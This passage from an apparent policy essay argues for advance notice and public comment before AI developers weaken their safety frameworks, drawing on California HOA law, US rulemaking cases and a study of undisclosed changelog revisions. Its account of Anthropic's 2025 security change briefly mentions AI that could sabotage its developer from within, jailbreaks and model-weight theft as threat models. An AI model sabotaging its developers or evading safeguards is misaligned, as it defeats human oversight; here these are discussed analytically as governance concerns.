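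Unlike an AI developer, a standards body usually brings together many organisations that have to reach agreement, and ANSI's rights to comment and appeal help stop a few of them from writing the standard to suit themselves. A developer writes its framework alone. It could read every comment carefully and still have nobody involved in the decision who disagreed with it. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that even open standards bodies are vulnerable to capture by industry and may suffer from a democratic deficit. Both problems would be worse with a single company.

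### Homeowners' associations

California's homeowners' associations are perhaps the most useful comparison, though they are the least prestigious of these rule-makers. An association manages the shared property of a condominium or planned development, and its board makes rules for the owners on matters such as parking and house colour. The California Senate Housing & Community Development Committee's *Common Interest Development Rules and Architectural Review* (2003) estimated that six million Californians lived in about 30,000 such developments.

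At the time, no state law stopped an association from changing its rules without telling the owners first. The committee called this problematic because the rules "can have a significant effect on member interests". The California Law Revision Commission, a state advisory body, had proposed a law in *Nonjudicial Dispute Resolution Under CID Law*. Its final recommendation is dated December 2002, and the legislature enacted it in 2003. The commission was trying to keep disputes out of court. It thought a fair procedure was more likely to produce a just decision, and that owners who disliked the decision would be more likely to accept it.

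Under the rules now in California Civil Code § 4340 and the sections after it, the board must send members the text of a proposed change, with a description of its purpose and effect, at least 28 days before making the change. It must consider members' comments, decide at a board meeting, and announce the change within 15 days of making it. It doesn't have to answer the comments in writing.

The board can make an emergency change without notice only if it judges that people's health or safety is in immediate danger, or that the association could soon lose a lot of money. The change lasts at most 120 days, and the board can't use the emergency power to adopt it again. Some decisions don't need the procedure, including those on maintaining the common areas, setting the owners' regular charges, and making legally required changes over which the board has no discretion.

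Owners can also overturn a change, unless it is an emergency change. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 4365* (2023), the owners of 5% of the homes can call a vote by asking within 30 days of the announcement. The association must hold the vote 35 to 90 days after the request. If a majority of a quorum votes against the change, the board can't adopt it again for a year, though it may adopt a different rule on the same subject.

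The 2003 draft required notice and an opportunity to comment, but made the detailed steps optional so that associations could design their own. The committee worried that nobody would know how much notice was enough, and that it might take lawsuits to find out. The code now prescribes the steps. A law that only told AI developers to "consult the public" would raise the same problem, and companies with large legal budgets would probably benefit from the uncertainty.

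The Senate committee's reason for these duties was that the rules affect people who had no say beforehand. An owner who dislikes a new rule can leave only by selling the home. This reason did not depend on associations being a kind of government, though some people thought of them that way. The California Law Revision Commission's *Nonjudicial Dispute Resolution Under CID Law* (2001) records that Barbara Wass, who sat on an association's board, urged the commission to treat associations as quasi-governmental. The commission's staff replied that her views fitted their draft.

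That reason applies to developers too, and in one respect more strongly, because someone at risk from a misused AI model can't sell and move away as a homeowner can. But homeowners agreed to obey the association when they bought their homes, and the association knows who they are and how many votes each has. A developer has no such list of the people its framework protects. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes, but the victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack may not have an account with any company. They could all be given a right to comment without anyone having to decide who is eligible, as a vote would require.

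The associations' law is weak on enforcement. An owner whose association ignores the procedure can only go to court, and the committee accepted that few owners could afford to. But the law also makes a rule valid only if the board substantially complied with the procedure when adopting it, so an association that skips steps risks having a rule it can't enforce.

A legislature could adapt this to AI by providing that an amendment made without consultation has no effect, so that the attorney general would keep enforcing the old framework. A developer that hastily weakened its framework would then lose the benefit of the change without anyone having to prove what harm it had done. The provision would need an exception for amendments that strengthen the framework. Otherwise, if a developer rushed to add a safeguard, only the weaker text might be enforceable.

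### The scholarly case for extending public duties

Legal scholars have argued for some time that private bodies doing public work should accept some of the duties of public ones. Jody Freeman's *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) is about governments that pay private firms to run services such as prisons or welfare programmes. Freeman argued that privatisation, which critics feared would make public duties disappear, could also extend them to private firms, because a government can require a firm to meet standards of openness and fairness as a condition of its contract.

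This theory fits ANSI better than FINRA, since ANSI also offers something valuable in return for good procedure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar bargain for AI. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would get protection from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models.

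Certification could require developers to consult on framework changes. A developer could then hardly complain that it had never exercised public power, because it would have accepted the duty in exchange for a legal privilege. However, Ball turns to private bodies partly because he expects ordinary regulation to adapt too slowly, and a long comment period would lose some of the speed he wants. If several certifying bodies compete for developers, there is also a risk that the one with the lightest procedure will attract the most, though Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

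In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart extended the argument beyond national governments. They observed that international bodies, including private ones such as the International Organization for Standardization, had come to do much of the work of regulators, and that norms of transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review were beginning to apply to them. This supports the idea that a body can owe such duties without a formal grant of power. But the bodies they described make rules for others to follow, while a safety framework governs only the company that wrote it, even if other developers borrow from it.

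Rory Van Loo writes about companies that are closer to AI companies. *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021) argues that large technology platforms act as private courthouses when they settle disputes over speech or sales, and that the law should set minimum procedures for them. He is mainly concerned with decisions about particular people, such as a seller who loses an account. Such a person has something specific at stake and knows it. If an AI developer relaxes a safeguard and people's risk of dying in an epidemic rises very slightly as a result, each of them has a much less definite complaint, although billions of people may share it.

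These proposals have met resistance. In a 2006 reply to the literature on global administrative law, Carol Harlow doubted that universal administrative principles could be found or would be especially desirable. One of her worries was that power would move from politics to courts. With AI, a more common objection is that administrative procedure is too slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support strict government control over the release of dangerous models, but warn that such procedure may be too burdensome because AI progress outpaces bureaucratic timetables. If that is a problem for a regulator with legal powers and a staff, it is also a reason for caution about applying the same procedure to a company.

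Mueller and Yoo would add that it is unfair to compare any arrangement with an ideal one. They note that mechanisms for democratic accountability often slow decisions, and that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. On this approach, a comment procedure should be compared with the current arrangement, in which a developer decides alone and explains itself afterwards. Even a modest procedure might improve on that, provided it didn't make developers promise less.

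### Limits on compelled speech

A developer that chooses to take comments raises no constitutional problem, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. A law requiring it to consult could raise one, because publishing a proposal, answering critics and giving reasons are all forms of speech, and US courts limit the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

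Businesses get less protection when the required statement is a plain fact about what they sell. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A duty to publish a framework's new text 30 days early, or to mark what had changed, would probably come close to this kind of disclosure.

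A duty to answer comments is riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it would make companies express views on contested subjects. California had defended the law as a transparency measure, but the court didn't think transparency was enough to justify the requirement.

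A developer could make a similar argument about a law that forced it to explain why it considers some risk of catastrophe acceptable. The state would reply that it was regulating a dangerous product, and the comparison with hate speech policies isn't exact. Still, the law would be easier to defend if it required the developer to disclose facts, such as which tests it relied on and which of its safeguards would change.

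Courts also consider how much work a procedure imposes. In 2022, two federal appeals courts disagreed about Florida and Texas laws that required platforms to explain their decisions to remove posts. One thought that requiring a detailed explanation for every removal was too burdensome for companies that remove millions of posts, while the other upheld a similar duty. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside in 2024 without settling the question. A developer that revises its framework a few times a year would find it harder to object to the volume of work.

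The waiting period is easier to defend because it mainly regulates what a developer does with its models. A developer that couldn't release a model until a change took effect might still call the delay a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow even a licensing scheme for releasing models, under the more lenient rules for administrative restraints. A pause of a few weeks before a safeguard lapses would burden developers less than a licensing requirement.

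## Advance notice: what changes, and when

Outsiders can respond to a change in a safety framework only if they hear about it in time and can tell which commitments it affects, and at the moment they often can do neither.

### What makes an agency's notice adequate

Section 553 doesn't require an agency to publish a draft of the rule or the evidence behind it. Courts have added most of the detailed requirements for notice.

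Courts generally expect an agency to disclose the important studies and data behind a proposal. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent back emission limits for cement plants, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given manufacturers the test results behind the limits in time for them to criticise the tests. This duty is open to challenge, and Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, argued in 2008 that it has no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act.

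The final rule can differ from the proposal. Otherwise, an agency would have to start again before it could act on anything it learned from the comments. But the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which roughly means that people following the process could have foreseen it. In the ammonia example, the agency could add heated housings for the sensors after reading about the frozen ones, but it couldn't use the same rule to abolish the plants' evacuation drills if its notice had never mentioned them.

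*Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985) illustrates a limit on how far a final rule can depart from the proposed one. The Department of Agriculture proposed new rules on the foods it would supply to mothers and young children through a nutrition programme. It discussed the sugar in cereal and juice, and kept flavoured milk on the list. After some commenters objected to flavoured milk, the department removed it from the final rule. A federal appeals court held that the chocolate makers had been given no reason to think flavoured milk might be removed, and ordered another round of comments.

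The Supreme Court described the aim of the notice requirement as fair notice in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). It accepted a final rule that on one point did the opposite of what the agency had proposed, because anyone who reads a proposal knows the agency might drop it.

For a safety framework, the equivalent test is whether someone who read the notice could tell that a particular commitment might change. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it was rewriting its framework would probably fail this test because it came without a draft. A developer that proposed relaxing its biological weapons threshold in a draft, and then relaxed its cybersecurity threshold in the final text, would need to give notice again.

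### Measuring what developers leave out

Zhu similarly asked whether someone who read only the account a developer publishes with a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Zhu collected the public versions of each safety framework from the twelve developers that have one, along with every changelog, redline and announcement. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether the verb is "must" or only "may".

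A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Rewording and renumbering don't count. Zhu treats a material change as announced if the developer's account identifies the commitment, or a specific group of commitments, and the direction of the change. The change is partially announced if the account identifies the right area but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account doesn't mention the area at all.

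The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's revision of February 2026 contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced three of them, partially announced five and made 13 silently. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 86% (18 of 21), and the lenient rate, which doesn't, is 62% (13 of 21). One partially announced change reduced how often Microsoft promised to discuss improving the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would know that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

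The table gives the results for the eight revisions that came with an account, which leaves out xAI's four.

| Revision | Material changes | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
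| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but contained no hint of 27 of the 86 changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was only 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate of all. Developers that listed more separate items tended to do better, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

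Zhu also looked at the direction of change, this time including xAI. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Developers also added 173 commitments. If those are included, the 230 changes make up about 48% of all material changes. Counting changes this way also gives every commitment equal weight, so it can't show whether a framework became weaker overall.

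Developers were less open about weakenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers seem to mention the areas where they loosened commitments about as often as those where they tightened them, but are less likely to state the direction of the change when they loosened them. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added.

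Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the company dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates". In its announcement, it said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI promised in its first framework to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In the second version, it kept only a clause that left outside testing to its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

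Meta did better with an arguably larger change. It wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But Meta had earlier replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file that kept the same version number. Among other edits, it deleted the words that extended the framework to models that only match the most capable existing ones.

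### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that language models did the checking. A system built on Claude, Anthropic's model, helped Zhu with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. The same model repeated the whole exercise three times and recoded the disputed entries without access to the earlier codes, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other person coded anything independently. Models from one family may share blind spots, and these models were also assessing their developer's disclosures.

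The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less closely on whether developers had announced them. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether developers had announced a change fully or only partially.

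The lenient rate depends heavily on such judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The unit of counting also matters, because developers often describe changes in groups, and a group of small commitments can produce several silent changes at once. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

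Some of the coding is also debatable. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. But Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 still included a promise to pause training in some circumstances. Another coder might have called it a clarification, though probably not a strengthening.

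Zhu had nothing outside AI to compare the frameworks with, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for this kind of document. But someone who relies on developers' own accounts will probably miss around half of the material changes or more.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each one strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. California's SB 53 requires only a justification for a material modification, which a company can give without identifying the commitments it changed.

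In March 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. It explained in the changelog that it wanted them to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this reason whether the tiers became stricter or looser, and they can't check the earlier version because it has been withdrawn.

In Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 of the RSP, the entry on the longer interval between evaluations is much better. Anthropic gave the old limit, the new limit of six months and its reason for the change, so a reader who thinks six months is too long knows what to object to.

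The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that covers how a framework changed as well as why. This is closer to what Zhu wants, but a developer could still satisfy it with a general description such as "we made our security requirements less prescriptive". Zhu found no sign that silence became less common after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones, though eight revisions are far too few to judge a law by.

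Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, which seems slightly too generous. In the redline for version 3.1 of the RSP, Zhu found 15 marked edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries failed to identify two of the five. The redline showed both, but readers had to work out the direction of each change. It also gave a new version number the same prominence as a change to a threshold.

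A redline with a short list of the material changes would be better than either alone. The list would take little work, since the people who drafted the changes already know what they are. Developers and critics would sometimes disagree about a change's direction, and 54 of the changes in Zhu's study moved in both directions. But readers could spot a misleading label much more easily with the old and new wording next to it.

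A duty to list changes would not by itself give anyone advance notice, because a developer could publish a complete list on the day the changes took effect.

### The security change of May 2025

Anthropic came close to doing that in May 2025. At the time, it grouped its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard required it to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights, including those by criminal groups and its own employees.

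In version 2.1 of the RSP, from March 2025, Anthropic promised to address most of the risk from insiders and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, it also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

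Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that it was applying its ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Opus 4 was the first model to get them. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it couldn't rule this out, and the RSP required the stronger protections in that case.

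Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its website, published a redline, and explained its reasoning in the changelog. ASL-3 addressed two dangers. The first was that a model might help people with basic technical training make weapons. Anthropic argued that this would become a serious threat if many people got access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The second was AI that could do the work of a junior researcher. There, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI might sabotage the company from within, which wouldn't require anyone to steal it.

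Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed. In a 23 May post in a running thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), he welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work.

Greenblatt's first concern was the size of the exemption, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covered most ways of working with a model, a large share of the technical staff might fall outside the standard. A broad exemption could also weaken protection against outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He found Anthropic's reasoning defensible for weapons but not for AI research, because a less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI work.

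Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have been breaking its old standard before changing it, since he wondered why else it would make the change when it did. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up, but outsiders had no way to tell. He did not think that Opus 4 itself posed a great danger, and he praised Anthropic for publishing its changes at all. He worried about what the same habit would mean for more dangerous models.

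Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, replied on 26 May with a partial defence. He agreed that a company shouldn't lower its standards at the last minute if it understood the risks well in advance, but he argued that companies don't have that understanding. They learn more as a decision approaches, and an honest company might reasonably conclude that its earlier standard was stricter than necessary. He acknowledged that a biased company would behave the same way and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

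Greenblatt answered that much of the point of a safety policy is that people can comment on it beforehand and press for something better. A last-minute change may leave them no time to understand it. He didn't want to forbid such changes, but thought people should regard them as somewhat bad by default, especially when the company doesn't explain the timing. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic, and suggested that a safety policy might specify a public comment period before changes take effect. He thought even a short one could help.

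Cotton-Barratt's general point is right, but it doesn't fit this case very well. None of the reasons in Anthropic's changelog depends on anything the company learned from testing Opus 4. They are arguments about how weapons and sabotage risks work, and Anthropic could have made them in March, when it last revised the policy. It may have discovered since then that protecting weights from its own researchers was harder than it had expected. That would be a legitimate reason for a late change, but it isn't the reason the company gave.

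### What 30 days would have changed

Suppose Anthropic had promised to publish any weakening of the RSP 30 days before it took effect. Anthropic would then have had to publish the narrower standard by 22 April to use it on 22 May.

Advance notice looks feasible. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, the company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next most advanced model, so it had been working towards the standard for some time. If it had included the new footnote in its March revision, outsiders would have had 52 days to read it before the release.

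If Anthropic really didn't see the need for the change until 14 May, the new wording would have taken effect on 13 June. To release Opus 4 on 22 May, it would have had to meet the older standard for another 22 days. The RSP already allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, but its example for security was to store the weights on an isolated network, which might not have suited a model that customers were using. If Anthropic could neither meet the older standard nor use temporary measures, it would have had to delay the release by about three weeks.

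Notice might also have brought better questions at a more useful time. Greenblatt posted his objection nine days after the change took effect and one day after the release. If Anthropic had published the change on 22 April and he had taken as long to respond, it would have had his questions by 1 May. It could have said how many employees the exemption covered and defined the systems it meant three weeks before the answers mattered. While the old standard still applied, outsiders could also have asked whether Anthropic was meeting it.

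Greenblatt might not have noticed the footnote in April, when there was no new model to draw attention to it. He also wrote that this kind of criticism takes a lot of time, and that he had other concerns about AI companies that he hadn't published for that reason. Notice helps only if someone competent is willing to read it. Anthropic might also have listened to the criticism and made the same change anyway.

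The agencies' 30-day rule, copied word for word, would not have required Anthropic to wait before making its change, because the rule exempts changes that relieve a restriction. The people who need protection under a safety framework are outside the company, so a company should have to wait before weakening its framework but not before strengthening it.

### Rivals and attackers

Developers could object that advance notice would reveal their plans to competitors. If Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 standard in April 2025, rivals might have guessed that it was about to release a model that needed ASL-3, and a month's warning of the launch would have been of some use to them.

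However, rivals would have learned little from this notice. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already said that its models would soon be near or past the weapons threshold. A notice also doesn't have to name a model or a release date. Developers sometimes choose to reveal much more, as OpenAI did when it made an early announcement about Astra instead of only revising a footnote. The objection is stronger when only one company gives notice than when every company has to. Stock exchanges also compete with each other, and they still have to file their rule changes publicly.

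The risk from attackers is more serious, because a developer that announces it will stop defending against certain insiders tells thieves whom to recruit. But Anthropic published that information on 14 May, and any developer that publishes its framework will eventually do the same. Notice would let attackers start preparing 30 days earlier, although the old protections would still be in place during that time. If a weakness is too dangerous to reveal a month ahead, it is probably also too dangerous to reveal on the day the protections lapse.

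The evidence for a change is harder to publish than the new text. An agency can usually release its studies, but a developer's best evidence for relaxing a safeguard might be a detailed account of how someone could build a biological weapon and why the model wouldn't help. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them, and few people would want it to publish those details.

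A developer could instead publish the full wording of a proposed change, mark where it had withheld evidence, and show that evidence to a few outside experts. Anthropic already has parts of this arrangement. In version 2.2 of the RSP, it planned to share its confidential list of dangerous weapons capabilities with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Since July 2026, it has also had to mark where it has removed material from its public risk reports.

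Outside experts would need to see the whole file, because otherwise the company could leave out whatever doesn't support its case. The US Federal Communications Commission once relied on staff studies of radio interference but published them with passages blacked out. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the appeals court in Washington ordered it to release the missing passages for comment, because an agency can't rely on the favorable parts of a study and hide the rest. Under current law, nobody could order a developer to do the same, so any promise to show reviewers the full evidence would have to be in the framework itself.

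## Public comment: who answers and whether it changes anything

A developer could publish a draft of its new framework, wait 30 days and ignore every comment it received. An agency can't safely do that, because a court may ask how it dealt with the objections.

### The duty to answer

Section 553 requires an agency to consider comments but doesn't explicitly require it to reply to them. Judges added that duty, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. Crews warns in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI* that such judge-made rules are now vulnerable, because the current Supreme Court looks for a basis in the statute's text. The duty to reply has survived so far, and the Court restated it in *Perez*, a case about mortgage-loan officers.

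In 1977, an appeals court enforced the duty to respond to comments in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products*. The Food and Drug Administration wanted processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that the required temperature would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The agency issued the rule without responding to this objection, and the court refused to enforce it against a whitefish processor. The agency might have been entitled to decide that preventing botulism was worth losing the product, but it had to say so.

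An agency doesn't have to agree with a comment or reply to each letter separately. Roughly, a comment is significant if it would give the agency reason to change the rule, assuming the commenter is right. In the ammonia example, the union's records of frozen sensors would easily qualify, but a letter that only called the proposal a disgrace would not.

In practice, it can be hard to predict which comments a court will consider significant. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines. Five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer a concern about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. The other four doubted that anyone had clearly raised that concern. Agencies therefore have good reason to answer nearly all comments at length.

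### The Gunning tests

English law has a shorter checklist for a fair consultation. In 1985, parents in the London borough of Brent challenged the way their council had consulted on reorganising its schools. The judge accepted four tests that the parents' barrister had proposed, now known by the name of the case, *Gunning*:

- The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
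- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It must allow enough time for this.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed the tests in a 2014 case about another London council, Haringey. The council had lost some of its funding for council tax relief and proposed to pass the shortfall on to recipients. It implied in its consultation papers that it had no other choice, although it could have raised the tax, cut services or used its reserves. The court held that the consultation was unfair because people could not respond sensibly without knowing about the alternatives.

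The tests bind public bodies, not companies. But English courts apply them even when a public body consults voluntarily, so they are a reasonable standard for a developer that chooses to consult. They also require the consulting body to keep an open mind. As Crews notes, the US Supreme Court has rejected the idea that the Administrative Procedure Act requires this of agencies.

Anthropic's security change of May 2025 would have failed at least the first and third tests, because outsiders saw the new wording only when it took effect. Anthropic explained why it thought the narrower standard was good enough, but the Haringey ruling suggests that a fair consultation would also have described the other options, such as releasing Claude Opus 4 later or using temporary security measures.

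### Whether comments change rules

Comments often change agencies' rules. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites studies that found such influence at agencies including the Federal Reserve, the EPA and the Departments of Transportation and Labor. But some commenters have much more influence than others.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that businesses were the only commenters who influenced the rules. They had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

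The imbalance was greater in a set of very technical rules. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat manufacturing and coke ovens. Law students coded the EPA's records of who had contacted it and its summaries of significant comments and its responses to them. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81% of the total. Public interest groups averaged 2.4 per rule and commented on fewer than half of the rules.

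The average rule attracted 22 significant points, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures have limitations. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for the weakenings and public interest groups for the strengthenings. They couldn't tell large changes from small ones, and they acknowledge that their coders often disagreed. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it could make concessions later.

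Much of the influence probably came before the comment period. The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outsiders before it proposed each rule. Of these, 84 were informal contacts with industry, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. An EPA official quoted in the study said that without industry's help the agency would write "ridiculous" rules because it didn't fully understand what it was regulating. The agency and the companies had often been discussing a proposal for years before the public saw it.

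Money seems to matter partly because it buys expertise. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 264,709 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to repeat their wording in the explanations published with the final rules. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Technical and legal sophistication explained a large share of the link between wealth and this repetition, while campaign donations explained little. An agency can repeat a commenter's words to reject them, so repetition is a better measure of attention than of influence on the rule.

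The type of request matters too. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* examined 708 issues that commenters raised on 12 rules with large economic effects. Agencies agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the text and 38% of requests to change its substance. They were as likely to agree when only one commenter had raised an issue as when several had.

The bias towards industry wouldn't carry over to safety frameworks in the same form. Companies lobby the EPA because the agency writes the rule, whereas an AI developer that wants a weaker framework can write one itself. But a developer would probably still find it easier to fix an unclear sentence than to reconsider a decision, and would probably pay most attention to people with technical knowledge. Favoring those people is mostly good when the subject is model security, but it becomes a problem if the only people with enough knowledge and time work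 for other AI companies.

### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

An open comment period also attracts organised campaigns. *Lost in the flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,049 campaigns, across 22 EPA rules, in which organisations got their supporters to send the agency identical or nearly identical comments. When the EPA published its responses, it cited these campaigns less often than it cited other comments. An earlier version of the study, *Lost in the Flood* (2019), concluded that the campaigns got some procedural acknowledgement but no substantive response.

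The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, argues that agencies shouldn't dismiss a comment for using a campaign's wording. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, and a person who signs a form letter may be just as sincere. That is a fair point about sincerity, but a thousand copies of an argument contain no more evidence than one, so the extra copies are useful mainly where a decision depends on what people want.

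Comment counts are also easy to fake. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to take part. One college student had submitted 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names. Readers could still have found arguments in the file, but they could not have used it to measure public opinion.

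AI has made it easier to produce comments that don't look alike. In 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority had received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against the plan, according to *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo by Skerry (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen. The comments may not have changed the result, since the proposal also had real opponents. But officials can treat 20,000 copies of the same letter as one campaign much more easily than 20,000 letters with different wording.

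Agencies have started using AI to read comments as well. Skerry describes an October 2025 lawsuit in which a student advocacy group tried to find out how far the Department of Education had relied on AI in its rulemaking, including to review and answer comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests testing such a tool on comments from an earlier rule that staff have already reviewed by hand. Otherwise, checking whether a summary has missed anything important could take as long as reading the comments.

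A developer could avoid most of these problems by promising to answer every significant argument once, however many people make it. Nobody would then gain anything by sending the same argument 20,000 times. AI might narrow the gap that Carpenter and colleagues found if it helps small charities write technical comments that used to require a law firm, though it can't supply facts the charities don't have.

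### Facebook's votes

Facebook tried notice and comment, along with a vote, on its own policies from 2009 to 2012. In February 2009, it had changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it use people's information indefinitely after they left. After widespread protests, it withdrew the change and announced that users would help write the replacement.

The first draft was open for comment for 30 days. Facebook (2009) promised to publish a summary of the most common and significant comments, with its responses "where appropriate". Users would then vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later policy changes would also have a comment period, but product decisions would not. The head of a business association welcomed this as a "notice and comment model of rulemaking".

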